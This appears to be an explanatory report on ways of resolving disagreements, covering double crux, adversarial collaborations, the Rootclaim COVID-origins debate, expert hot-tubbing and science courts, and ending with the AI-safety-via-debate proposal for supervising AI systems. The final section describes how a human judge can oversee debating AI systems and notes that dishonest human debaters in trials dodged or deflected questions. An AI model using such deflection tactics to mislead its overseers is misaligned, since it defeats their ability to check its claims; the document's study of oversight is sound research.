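Staff at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux for use in conversation. They had noticed that people who want to win an argument have good reason to hide how their beliefs fit together, because an opponent who knows which belief supports the others knows what to attack. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, describes a debater who hides his real reason in a list of eleven and hopes that his opponent will waste time on the rest. Two people who would rather find the truth can save a lot of effort by telling each other which reasons their views depend on.

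Suppose one person believes a claim and another doesn't. A double crux is a second claim they disagree about that could change either person's mind about the first. The believer would give up the first claim if the second turned out to be false, and the doubter would accept the first claim if the second turned out to be true.

For example, Ines wants her city to make its buses free, and Tom doesn't. Ines expects less traffic because people would leave their cars at home. Tom doesn't, because he thinks most of the new passengers would be people who walk now. Their friend Dora asks Ines what she would want if traffic stayed the same, and Ines says she'd rather spend the money on running more buses. Dora then asks Tom what he would think if a tenth of the cars disappeared, and he says he'd support free buses.

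Dora has followed *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, a guide by the instructor who has taught the method most at CFAR. She checked that she understood Ines's reason and that it was a crux for Ines. Then she found out whether Tom disagreed with it and whether it was a crux for him too. Ines and Tom can now write down the claim that free buses would cut car traffic by at least a tenth, and check it against cities that have made their buses free. If they disagree about what happened in those cities, they can look for a double crux for that disagreement.

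If Ines and Tom disagree about the policy only because they disagree about traffic, they will agree about the policy as soon as they learn what happens to traffic. The imaginary pair Alice and Bob were in the same position, since they disagreed about extinction only because they disagreed about economic growth.

Sabien counts the conversation as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if neither has changed their view of the policy. They have settled the disagreement in this report's sense, by locating and narrowing it. They also need to check that they mean the statements they accepted, and CFAR recommends spending some time imagining each answer. Tom, for example, may realise that he would still object to the cost.

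### Evidence for double crux, and where it breaks down

Sabien acknowledges that nobody has formally studied the technique. The evidence is mostly reports from participants and instructors. In one set of CFAR's data, about half of the participants said they had found a double crux, and those who did tended to find the conversation more valuable. But people who have spent several days at a workshop may be inclined to think it worked, and so may the people who run it.

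Even if the conversations go well, looking for a double crux may not be the reason. CFAR expects participants to start with some humility, good faith and curiosity, and to believe that the question has a true answer. Two people like that might do just as well without a procedure. A fair test would compare people who use the procedure with equally patient people who simply talk, but nobody seems to have run one. The closest thing to a test is the AI-risk forecasting study, in which opponents spent weeks looking for cruxes and hardly converged, but it had no comparison group.

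The method also takes a long time. *The Basic Double Crux pattern* reports that its author usually sets aside at least four hours for a real disagreement, and spends most of it dealing with defensiveness and working out what each person means. One reader of the guide found that double crux works most easily on disagreements that were uninteresting or easy to resolve anyway.

Two people can also find a double crux that doesn't help them. One reader tried the method on whether advertising does more harm than good and found that the double crux was how bad the harms were. It qualified because either person would have changed sides if wrong about it, but it only restated the original question. Another reader described a group that argued about something like whether a surgeon was making the right cuts, though none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they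 should have been reading a textbook.

The most serious problem is that many beliefs have no crux. The historian with twenty small arguments for the letter's authenticity would hardly change his mind if he lost any one of them. Suppose a third of informed people have a single decisive reason for their view on some subject. If opponents are paired at random, both will have such a reason in only about one pair in nine, and they would still need to share the same one.

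Cruxes may be more common than this suggests, because reasons that look separate can depend on one assumption. Suppose a school caretaker wants a new boiler and cites fuel bills, repairs, cold classrooms and a government grant. The treasurer accepts all of this but still says no. She eventually reveals that she expects the school to close in three years, which the caretaker had never considered. Such disagreements are probably most common among colleagues who want similar things and have to decide what to do. Experts who have debated a theory for years are less likely to have missed such a simple explanation.

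CFAR advises people without a single crux to say so. For instance, someone might have eight reasons for a belief and need any five of them to be true. An opponent who is told this knows to refute at least four. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, a CFAR instructor recommends writing down all the main considerations and taking them one at a time. This needs paper and a firm facilitator, because nearly everyone tries to jump between considerations until they are sure that nobody will forget their other concerns. The same worry may also lead people to change the basis of their argument during a debate, and a written list would help them stop.

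Opponents can also do without a shared crux. They can list the considerations that matter most to each of them, start with the one most likely to change somebody's mind, and move on when discussing it stops being productive. Ines might spend half an hour on a question that matters only to Tom, and he could then do the same for her. This approach suits beliefs that rest on many considerations better than double crux does. Like ranking arguments by strength, it depends on people knowing roughly how much each argument counts for them.

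### The protocol for an adversarial collaboration

Researchers usually test their own theories, and they tend to choose tests that their theories will pass. According to Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), psychology's recent failures to replicate well-known findings show that even scientists who know this bias well often can't overcome it. An opponent who helps choose the test can offset the bias.

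The likelihood ratio, used here to measure an argument's strength, shows why. Suppose a researcher picks an experiment that will support his theory 90% of the time if the theory is true and 80% of the time if it is false. A supportive result then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. His opponent would reject that experiment and might insist on one with probabilities of 80% and 10%, which would give a supportive result a ratio of 8. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. Her paper *severity and adversarial collaborations* quotes Ceci and colleagues, who argue that opponents have a strong motive to test each other's predictions severely, and that this should make the results more credible.

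Opponents had tried joint experiments before Daniel Kahneman named them "adversarial collaborations". In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got conflicting results on whether workers try harder when they help to set their own goals. They designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the neutral party, and traced most of the conflict to the instructions. Erez had told people their goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them. Both accepted this explanation, which neither would have found by defending their own results.

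Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, published a protocol for later projects, which Kahneman had drafted and they revised after trying it. Its main points are:

- Before the first study, each side names results that would change its mind at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret results that go against it. The arbiter writes this down.
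- If the two sides disagree about unpublished data, they repeat that experiment first.
- Everyone accepts that the first study won't be conclusive, and each side may propose one more.
- The arbiter settles disputes about the design, controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
- The opponents write a single article. If they still disagree, each adds a separate discussion of limited length.
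- They work to deadlines, because delay tends to cause quarrels.

The written predictions prevent arguments about who expected what. Kahneman had noticed that people who dislike a result quickly think of explanations for it, so the protocol requires them to test those explanations in the extra experiments.

### Linda the bank teller

The dispute concerned a puzzle by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people about Linda, an outspoken and very bright philosophy graduate of 31 who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky thought people made it because they judged how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

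Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer found that the mistake disappeared when they asked how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each group. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that it disappeared only because the same people had answered both questions and could see that one group contained the other. When they asked different people each question, the average estimate was again higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers".

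Hertwig blamed the mistake on the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, and a person who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" may likewise count all the bank tellers and all the feminists. He tested this on students in Munich, with 30 in each group. On average, they estimated that 132 out of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When Hertwig changed the second phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate for it was only 125, and the mistake disappeared.

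The two sides then began to work together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled anyone in his study. He agreed with Hertwig that "who are" would prevent the mistake, because he thought it strongly hinted at the right interpretation. They disagreed about another phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig expected no conjunction effect with it, because its meaning was clear, but Kahneman expected people to make the mistake anyway.

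Mellers collected the data for three experiments. Each person estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In the first experiment they also estimated the number of high school teachers. These are the average estimates:

| Description | Experiment 1: one other group to judge | Experiment 2: no other group | Experiment 3: five other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
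| Feminist bank tellers, using "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, using "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Feminist bank tellers, using "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, people made the mistake with all three phrases. Kahneman was right about "and are", but both men were wrong about "who are". But a similar story about a man called James produced no conjunction effects, even with "and".

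Hertwig suspected the high school teachers had influenced the answers, so he proposed leaving the teachers out. In the second experiment, the mistake disappeared with both of his clearer phrases and remained with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman thought people reason more carefully when they see only one description, so he proposed adding five other groups and asking people to rank all six before estimating the numbers. The mistake then came back with "and are", for both Linda and James.

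The experiment each man proposed had therefore supported his own view. If they had worked separately, each could have published his result as a refutation of the other, and readers would have had two contradictory articles. Because they had to publish all three experiments together, it was obvious that having other groups to judge affected the results, which none of the three researchers had expected.

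Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant. Kahneman wrote that Experiments 1 and 3 had conclusively ruled out ambiguity as the cause, and he admitted that Experiment 2 had been a complete surprise. He suggested that comparing groups makes people think in terms of typical members, while a single description draws their attention to the wording. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity had mattered less in Experiments 1 and 3, but he still thought it explained Experiment 2. He noticed that the five extra groups had hardly changed the estimate for "and are", which rose from 21.8 to 22.8. The effect had returned mainly because the estimate for plain bank tellers had fallen from 21.4 to 14.3. He concluded that a researcher could make the mistake appear or disappear by choosing which other groups to include.

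Mellers and colleagues thought the project had succeeded even though it didn't produce agreement, because it led to a surprising result and new testable hypotheses. For example, Kahneman predicted that the mistake would return in Experiment 2 if people had to do something else at the same time. Whether it would return was a much better question than whether frequencies make people rational.

### Two theories of consciousness

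A much larger project tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and in humans the important network lies mostly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop, people become conscious of information when their brains broadcast it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to the broadcast.

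Supporters of both theories registered predictions in advance, and laboratories with no stake in either theory ran the experiments. The team, called the Cogitate Consortium, showed 256 people images such as faces and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity. It published the results in *Nature* in April 2025.

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
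|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what someone sees | The back of the brain is enough | The prefrontal cortex represents it too | The prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of picture, but not about details such as which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays visible | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasted, and the second prefrontal response was mostly missing |
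| Which areas work in synchrony | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and some synchrony between front and back |

Both theories failed an important test. The missing synchrony was a problem for integrated information theory because its supporters think consciousness depends on the connections within that network. The missing second response was a problem for the workspace theory because people presumably notice when a picture vanishes, and according to the theory the brain should then broadcast the change.

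Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain, and thought the recordings might have covered too little of that area to detect the synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory emphasised the information in the prefrontal cortex. They suggested that people may have paid little attention to the picture vanishing, since their task didn't require it.

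Critics outside the project objected to the test. The team announced its first results in June 2023, and some press reports presented them as a success for integrated information theory. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions that particular supporters had made but that didn't follow from the theory's central ideas. Other scientists thought the accusation was unfair and inflammatory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who belonged to neither camp, said nobody should have expected one experiment to refute either theory, because the two differed so much in what they assumed and tried to explain.

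The critics identified a real weakness of agreed tests. A failed prediction is strong evidence against a theory only when the result would be unlikely if the theory were true. If supporters can drop the prediction and keep the rest of the theory, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky's theory survived the fossil record in much the same way. But supporters of both theories of consciousness had publicly committed to their predictions, so readers can at least see which ones failed and judge the explanations.

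### Agreeing on the numbers but not on what they mean

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whose beliefs are more rigid. Some think conservatives are more rigid than liberals, some think the two are about equally rigid, and some think extremists on both sides are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought supporters of all three views together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*.

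They began by listing 44 ways of measuring rigidity, then removed any that at least one of them considered flawed. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for or against it. The team then tested political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. One pair was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. The moderator who analysed all the data had never been the first author of work supporting any of the three views.

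Across two studies of 6,181 Americans, political views made only a tiny difference to how much people changed their beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more conservative changed their beliefs by about 0.6 to 1 point less. People who were one standard deviation more politically extreme changed theirs by 1 to 1.5 points less. If rigidity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time.

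Bowes and colleagues agreed on the size and direction of these differences and that their practical importance was doubtful, but they expected supporters of two of the theories to claim victory. People who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference mostly went in that direction and never significantly in the other, while people who think both sides are equally rigid can point out that it was nearly zero. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter, because there was no obvious figure to choose. If they had agreed that anything below five points was too small to matter, they would have had a clear verdict against the theory that conservatives are more rigid, at least on this measure.

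Giving every opponent a veto removed measures that unfairly favoured one side, but it may also have removed some good ones. A psychologist who thinks the best evidence lies among the other 43 measures has little reason to change her mind.

Language models may make it easier to find the points on which opponents disagree. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (June 2026), describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the group shown is also a minority in their own community. The researchers used AI models to extract each camp's claims, find the main disagreements and draft experiments. The scientists improved the drafts and ran two experiments that varied both the faces and the communities. People did overestimate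 more when the group was also a minority in their community. After the camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

This is one of the clearer cases of convergence, but it provides little evidence about the AI's effect, because the project wasn't compared with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. The camps may have converged because their question was narrow and had a measurable answer, which they could accept without giving up a theory of the mind.

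### Changed minds and better questions

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of people who had taken part in such projects. Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Only about a third of the respondents said clearly that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs.

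All 29 came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one. The researchers knew of one project whose members had given up on a joint article, and others probably failed unnoticed, so the true rate of changed minds could be much lower. Tetlock and Clark also relied on what participants remembered, and they have promoted and taken part in adversarial collaboration themselves.

None of the 29 said that the results had favoured the opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. If most projects had produced a clear winner, about half of the participants should have lost. Perhaps the losers didn't reply or didn't think they had lost, or perhaps few projects had a loser. An arbiter who had worked on several projects thought that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand, and that the results hadn't given anyone a reason to change their mind completely.

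Participants were much more positive about the research. Most thought it was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Although it took more effort than an ordinary project, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Most reported little or no personal conflict, partly because arbiters paused heated meetings and sometimes negotiated with each side in separate email threads. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which group was which, so that her preferences couldn't affect the results.

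Several participants became more sceptical of their whole field. While arguing about experimental designs, they had seen how easily a researcher can choose one that supports his own view. They may therefore have changed their minds more about how much to trust published experiments than about the disputed theory.

Adversarial collaborations seem to improve the question more reliably than they change beliefs. Hertwig and Kahneman started with a dispute about whether frequencies prevent a mistake, and finished by asking how comparisons affect it. This can disappoint people who hoped for a winner, but it helps other researchers, who have no position to defend and can take up the new question. It also helps readers who want to know what the evidence shows, because both opponents have checked the description of it. Isch and colleagues suggest that journals accept such studies before the results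 are in, since careful and modest conclusions are otherwise hard to publish.

People who expect to lose may refuse to take part, so the method could miss the theories that most need testing. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters if the leading ones decline. A supporter with less at stake may find it easier to admit defeat, although the leading supporters could then say that this person didn't represent them.

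### Argument maps and moderators

Some reformers would rather improve the debate itself by using argument maps. An argument map is a diagram with the main claim at the top, reasons and objections below it, and replies below those. Readers can see which objections have no reply, and a debater who changes the subject has to say where the new point belongs. Maps also stop people from repeating themselves, since each point needs to appear only once.

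In the 1990s, the political scientist Robert Horn and his team mapped the debate about whether computers can think, using seven posters to fit more than 800 claims and replies. The posters made a sprawling literature much easier to follow, but philosophers went on disagreeing about the question. Mapping arguments seems to help students analyse them, but there is much less evidence that it brings experts closer to agreement.

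Sceptics think that such tools solve the wrong problem. Experts who have argued for years usually know the main arguments and where they fit, but disagree about how strong they are, which an ordinary map doesn't show. In a map of the dispute over the queen's letter, the watermark and each of the small arguments would get one box apiece, so the map could mislead readers in the same way as paragraphs of equal length. The historians could write a likelihood ratio in each box, but they would probably write different ones. A map also can't give experts a motive to concede anything.

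A moderator, unlike a diagram, can ask a debater whether he has answered the question, or stop him from spending ten minutes on a point his opponent doesn't care about. CFAR suggests a version for three people, in which whoever is saying least tries to work out how the other two are misunderstanding each other and explains it to them. Someone in that role could have helped Hanson and Yudkowsky in their first week. But most of the calls in the AI-risk study had moderators, and opponents who understood each other fairly well still disagreed.

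The sceptics are mostly right about mature disputes, but a good argument map or moderator can still show people what to investigate. For example, if someone had mapped the debate between Shapley and Curtis, van Maanen's measurements of rotation in spiral nebulae would have stood out as the thing to check.

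## Debating for a judge or an audience

A debate can be useful even if neither debater changes his mind, because other people may learn from it. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong writer, came to accept this in the same thread as the comment about 500-page debates. Debate had annoyed him for years because it seemed to make people more stubborn, and he was frustrated that Hanson and Yudkowsky had written so much and changed their minds so little. Then other people pointed out how many facts, arguments and ways of thinking about AI the two had given their readers. Arnold still doubted that fully adversarial debate was the best format for humans.

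But readers can find a debate interesting without getting any better at judging the question. Fifteen years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, its readers were still arguing about whose predictions had done better. Arnold's defence is much stronger if following a debate helps people judge the question better, and if the people who need the information see it.

### What two advocates can do for a judge

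There is a good theoretical reason to expect debates to inform third parties. Suppose a judge wants to know whether a factory has polluted a river. Scientists have taken 20 independent water samples. Each clean sample doubles the odds that the factory is innocent, and each dirty one halves them. The factory's lawyer has seen all 20 but shows the judge only the 4 clean ones. If the judge takes these at face value, she will multiply those odds by 16.

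She could do much better if she knew that there were 20 samples and that the lawyer would have shown her every clean one. She could then infer that the other 16 were dirty. The dirty samples outnumber the clean ones by 12, so she should multiply the odds of pollution by 2¹², or 4,096.

A judge rarely knows how much an advocate has left out. A lawyer for the local residents solves this problem by showing the judge the 16 dirty samples. Neither lawyer has to be fair, as long as both want to win and have time to present everything that helps them. Self-persuasion makes it hard to change debaters' minds, but it may help the judge, because a committed advocate will search harder for evidence.

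The judge still has to be able to tell a clean sample from a dirty one. She also needs to hear all the evidence, and the readers of Nora's and Len's articles about the shipwreck saw only part of it. In real debates, the judge may lack either the ability or the evidence.

### The Rootclaim debate

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim to investigate disputed claims by estimating likelihood ratios and multiplying them. He was so confident in its conclusions that he offered to bet $100,000 against anyone who disagreed with one. Rootclaim requires both sides to put their money in escrow first. If nobody expects the truth to become known without a debate, the two sides debate before judges they have both accepted.

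Rootclaim concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 had probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, thought people had caught it from an animal, and he took the bet. Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a $1,000 fee, describes the 2023–24 debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

The money was a large part of Miller's savings. He thought an unbiased judge had about an 80% chance of siding with him, so he put the risk of losing both judges at 20% × 20%, or 4%. This assumes the judges' mistakes would be independent. If the same problem, such as a bad performance on the night, would mislead both judges, the risk was closer to 20%.

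The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. They could ask questions, and either could declare a draw.

The debaters divided the subject into three sessions totaling about 15 hours. The first was about where the earliest cases appeared. Miller argued that the first confirmed patient was a vendor at the Huanan seafood market, that half of the first 40 patients had links to the market, and that infections there clustered around stalls selling wild animals. Wilf replied that the other half had no known link, and that doctors had found so many market cases because they were looking for them. Miller answered that the authorities had only started looking for market cases on 30 December, after these patients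 fell ill. He also argued that the virus couldn't have been spreading for long beforehand, because cases doubled about every three and a half days, so an outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have infected 256 times as many people.

The second session was about the virus's genes, and the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place. He focused on the furin cleavage site, a short genetic sequence that helps the virus infect human airways. None of the virus's known close relatives has one. In 2018 the Wuhan laboratory had joined American scientists in a grant proposal to add such sites to bat viruses. Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, that the Americans were supposed to do that part of the work, and that the laboratory's published lists included no virus similar enough to start from. He added that no engineer had ever used this odd version of the site, and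 that virologists would have expected it to work badly.

In the third session, the debaters discussed how to combine all this evidence into a probability.

Because each session had a topic, each side had to respond to the other's best evidence, and did so in great detail. For instance, Wilf mentioned a Mr Chen, who had no connection to the market and had reportedly fallen ill on 8 December, before the vendor. Miller had found an interview in which Mr Chen said he had gone to hospital on 8 December about his teeth and caught the virus there on 16 December. Wilf objected that whoever infected Mr Chen must still have had the virus before he did, and that nobody had linked that person to the market.

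Both judges decided in Miller's favour.

### How much the market was worth

The judges relied mainly on ordinary judgement. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a probability calculation. He wasn't sure a calculation was appropriate, but he felt obliged to give Rootclaim one after criticising its figures at length. Van Treuren tried judgement and calculation separately and was relieved when they gave the same answer. He thought explicit probabilities made reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective, since people still use intuition to choose the numbers.

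Miller's argument about the market shows why they were cautious. He said a virus from animals would be expected to start spreading at a place that sold wild animals, whereas one that escaped from a laboratory could surface anywhere. About 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so he gave the early cluster of cases there a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 in favour of an animal origin.

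Wilf thought both probabilities in this ratio were wrong. Before 2020, few people had considered markets a likely place for such a virus to reach humans, so he gave a cluster at the market a probability below 3% even if the virus came from an animal. He thought the probability was at least 1% if the virus came from the laboratory, because the market was crowded and badly ventilated and other seafood markets later had outbreaks. These figures give a ratio of at most 3. Alexander talked to both men and settled on about 500.

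Wilf also complained that the judges had penalised him for being careful. He had argued that nobody should trust very large ratios on a subject like this, because an unnoticed mistake is always more likely than a coincidence of 1 in 10,000. He could have claimed odds of a million to one against the furin cleavage site evolving naturally, but he used a ratio of only 20. A judge who took Miller's 10,000 and Wilf's 20 at face value would favour Miller by 500 to 1. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, wrote that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides' numbers, they settled on something like an average, which favoured the side with the more extreme numbers.

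The judges denied that their calculations had decided the verdict, and Alexander found Wilf's evidence weaker because much of it did not hold up under questioning. But Wilf was right that if judges settle on a midpoint between the two sides, a debater who honestly allows for his own mistakes will lose to one who doesn't.

Miller also showed a slide that multiplied the odds of about twenty improbable steps as if they were independent, which gave odds of around 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 against a laboratory leak. Two of the steps were separate oddities in the furin cleavage site, but a scientist testing unusual sites might well have chosen both. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reports that Miller later said he hadn't meant these odds seriously.

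Miller, Wilf, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer made six calculations, and their results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. The four people who weren't debating still differed by a factor of 50, even though they had heard the same evidence.

### Whether anyone was convinced

By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its estimated probability of a laboratory leak. Wilf respected the judges but thought they had made mistakes, and he offered Miller a rematch, which Miller declined. In *COVID origins debate*, Wilf (2024) complained that Alexander didn't seem to have had enough time to study Rootclaim's analysis properly.

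Many viewers did change their minds. Alexander's probability of an animal origin rose from about 50% to 90%, so he treated the debate as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Another viewer's probability of a laboratory leak fell from 65–80% to below 10%. People betting on the result of the debate initially gave Wilf a 70% chance of winning, and they moved towards Miller as the recordings came out. But on a separate betting market about the origin of the virus, the probability of a leak fell only from about 70% to 60%. Either most of those bettors hadn't watched the debate, or they thought Miller was the better debater but wasn't right.

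Miller's skill makes the verdict harder to interpret. He remembered the details of a huge number of studies and had slides ready for almost any objection. In his closing argument, Wilf admitted Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. Wilf later proposed holding future debates in writing, to give a slower debater time to look things up. He also suggested asking the judges more often what they were thinking. Alexander liked both ideas but doubted they would have changed this result.

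Critics raised new objections after the verdict. In the comments Alexander collected, one reader argued that the market's raccoon dogs, which Miller had suggested as the source, came from the wild near Wuhan, about a thousand miles from the bats that carry related viruses. Alexander replied that the study this reader cited reported only that some of the animals had wounds suggesting they had been trapped. Another critic repeatedly pointed out that Miller had confused two kinds of laboratory mice, a mistake Miller had already admitted during the debate. Neither objection seriously damages the verdict, but they show that 15 hours weren't enough to cover everything people considered relevant.

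How much an onlooker should learn from the verdict alone depends on how accurate and independent the judges are. Suppose judges in debates like this get the right answer 80% of the time, whichever side is right. One judge's decision then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so an onlooker who began with even odds should become 80% confident in the winning side. If two independent judges agree, she should be 94% confident. These judges wrote separate decisions, but they heard the same mismatched debaters, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

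Some other assessments agreed with the verdict. A group of superforecasters put the chance of an animal origin at about 75%, although they listed the debate among their ten most interesting sources, so their view wasn't entirely independent. A survey of 168 scientists also favoured an animal origin. But in January 2025, the CIA concluded with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, an expert group at the World Health Organization said most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it couldn't rule out a leak because China hadn't shared important information. Since nobody has established the origin, this case can't show whether the format leads judges to the truth.

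It does show that a debate can teach people a lot under good conditions. Alexander thought he had learned more from watching for 15 hours than he would have from 15 hours of his own research. He gave much of the credit to the judges, and doubted that organisers could find such good ones for every subject. In this case, the stakes were high enough to justify paying the judges, and plenty of intelligent people were still undecided, whereas any competent judge of a debate about whether the Earth is flat would already have made up her mind.

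### Experts in court

Courts have much more experience using debates to inform a third party. In most English-speaking countries, each side hires its own experts, and the lawyers question them one at a time, sometimes days apart. Lawyers can consult several experts and call the one whose opinion helps their case most. They also choose what to ask, so two experts can each testify for hours without answering each other's main point.

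Australian courts and tribunals developed an alternative called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The experts meet before the hearing, usually without the lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on, and why. At the hearing they give evidence together. The judge takes them through the disagreements one by one, and they can question each other as well as answer the lawyers.

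This method addresses both parts of the LessWrong commenter's complaint. The list sets the scope, and if an expert changes the subject, someone present knows enough to object. Writing the list can also narrow the dispute before the judge hears any evidence. For example, two engineers might agree on why a wall collapsed and disagree only about whether the builder should have noticed the crack. The court then doesn't need to spend a day on the strength of the concrete.

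People who have used the method generally like it. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated it in 2005, and most of its members thought it made the experts' evidence easier to compare. Hazel Genn, a British legal scholar, studied a small pilot in Manchester a few years later and heard similar praise from judges, lawyers and experts, who also thought it saved time. English courts have formally allowed the method since 2013, and a review for the Civil Justice Council in 2016 was also favourable.

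These evaluations relied mostly on the participants' opinions. A judge may find a discussion clearer without reaching a more accurate decision, and courts rarely find out later what happened. The Australian legal scholar Gary Edmond argued in 2009 that judges had become enthusiastic about the method without much evidence that it made experts more reliable. A confident expert can also dominate a joint session, as Miller's fluency may have helped him.

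### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a similar institution for public disputes about science, and in 1976 a task force advising the White House recommended trying it. In this "science court", advocates for each side would list the factual claims they considered important. Any claim the other side accepted would stand. The advocates would argue about the rest and cross-examine each other in front of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. These judges would then publish their conclusions about the facts and leave policy decisions to the government.

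The proposal attracted a lot of support, but the government never carried out the planned trial. Many critics doubted that the court could separate facts from values. For example, the choice between asking "Has anyone shown that this chemical is harmful?" and "Has anyone shown that it is safe?" strongly affects who will win. Others worried that politicians would treat a verdict as final when the evidence was still uncertain, or thought that a contest between advocates was a bad way to do science.

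A dispute in Minnesota showed how hard it could be to agree on the scope of a debate. In 1977 the state's governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court to examine a high-voltage power line that many farmers opposed. The farmers worried about their health, but they also objected to having the line cross their land to supply other people with electricity. A court confined to scientific facts couldn't deal with that objection, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

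### Following one sub-claim at a time

The judges in the Rootclaim debate needed 100 hours each because they had to weigh everything. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a format for supervising advanced AI that would take much less of the judge's time. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can focus on one disputed part of an argument, then on one part of that part, until they reach something the judge can check.

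Suppose a charity's treasurer says its 1,024 payments last year came to £90,000, and an auditor says the total was lower. The judge has time to look at only one receipt. The auditor asks the treasurer for the totals of the first 512 payments and the last 512. If the £90,000 figure is false, at least one of these totals must be false too, or they won't add up to £90,000. The auditor picks a false one and asks the treasurer to split it in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single payment, and the judge checks it against the receipt.

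She has checked less than a thousandth of the accounts, but she can be confident that the treasurer was wrong. This works because the auditor knows where the mistake is. In a later presentation, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras similarly say that the debaters understand the whole tree of relevant information, while the human verifies just one path down it.

Irving and colleagues use results from computer science to show how powerful debate could be. A judge working alone can confirm an answer if it has a short proof that she can check. This covers a class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, she can also get correct answers to problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. One such problem is deciding whether White can force a win in a board game of limited length. A written proof would need to include White's reply to every move Black could make, at every turn. With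 two perfect players, the judge only needs to watch one game and see who wins.

The theory assumes that both debaters play perfectly. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) announced a web version to let people see how the idea worked in practice. Two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who can't see the photograph and may check only one pixel.

### Trials with human debaters

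*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes much harder tests. The team used short physics puzzles that their debaters understood well but that confused most other people. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

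Their early debates had few rules and didn't work reliably, even with intelligent judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones. They also did well when they could choose how to approach the problem, because the honest debater spent her time attacking a misleading approach and never explained a better one.

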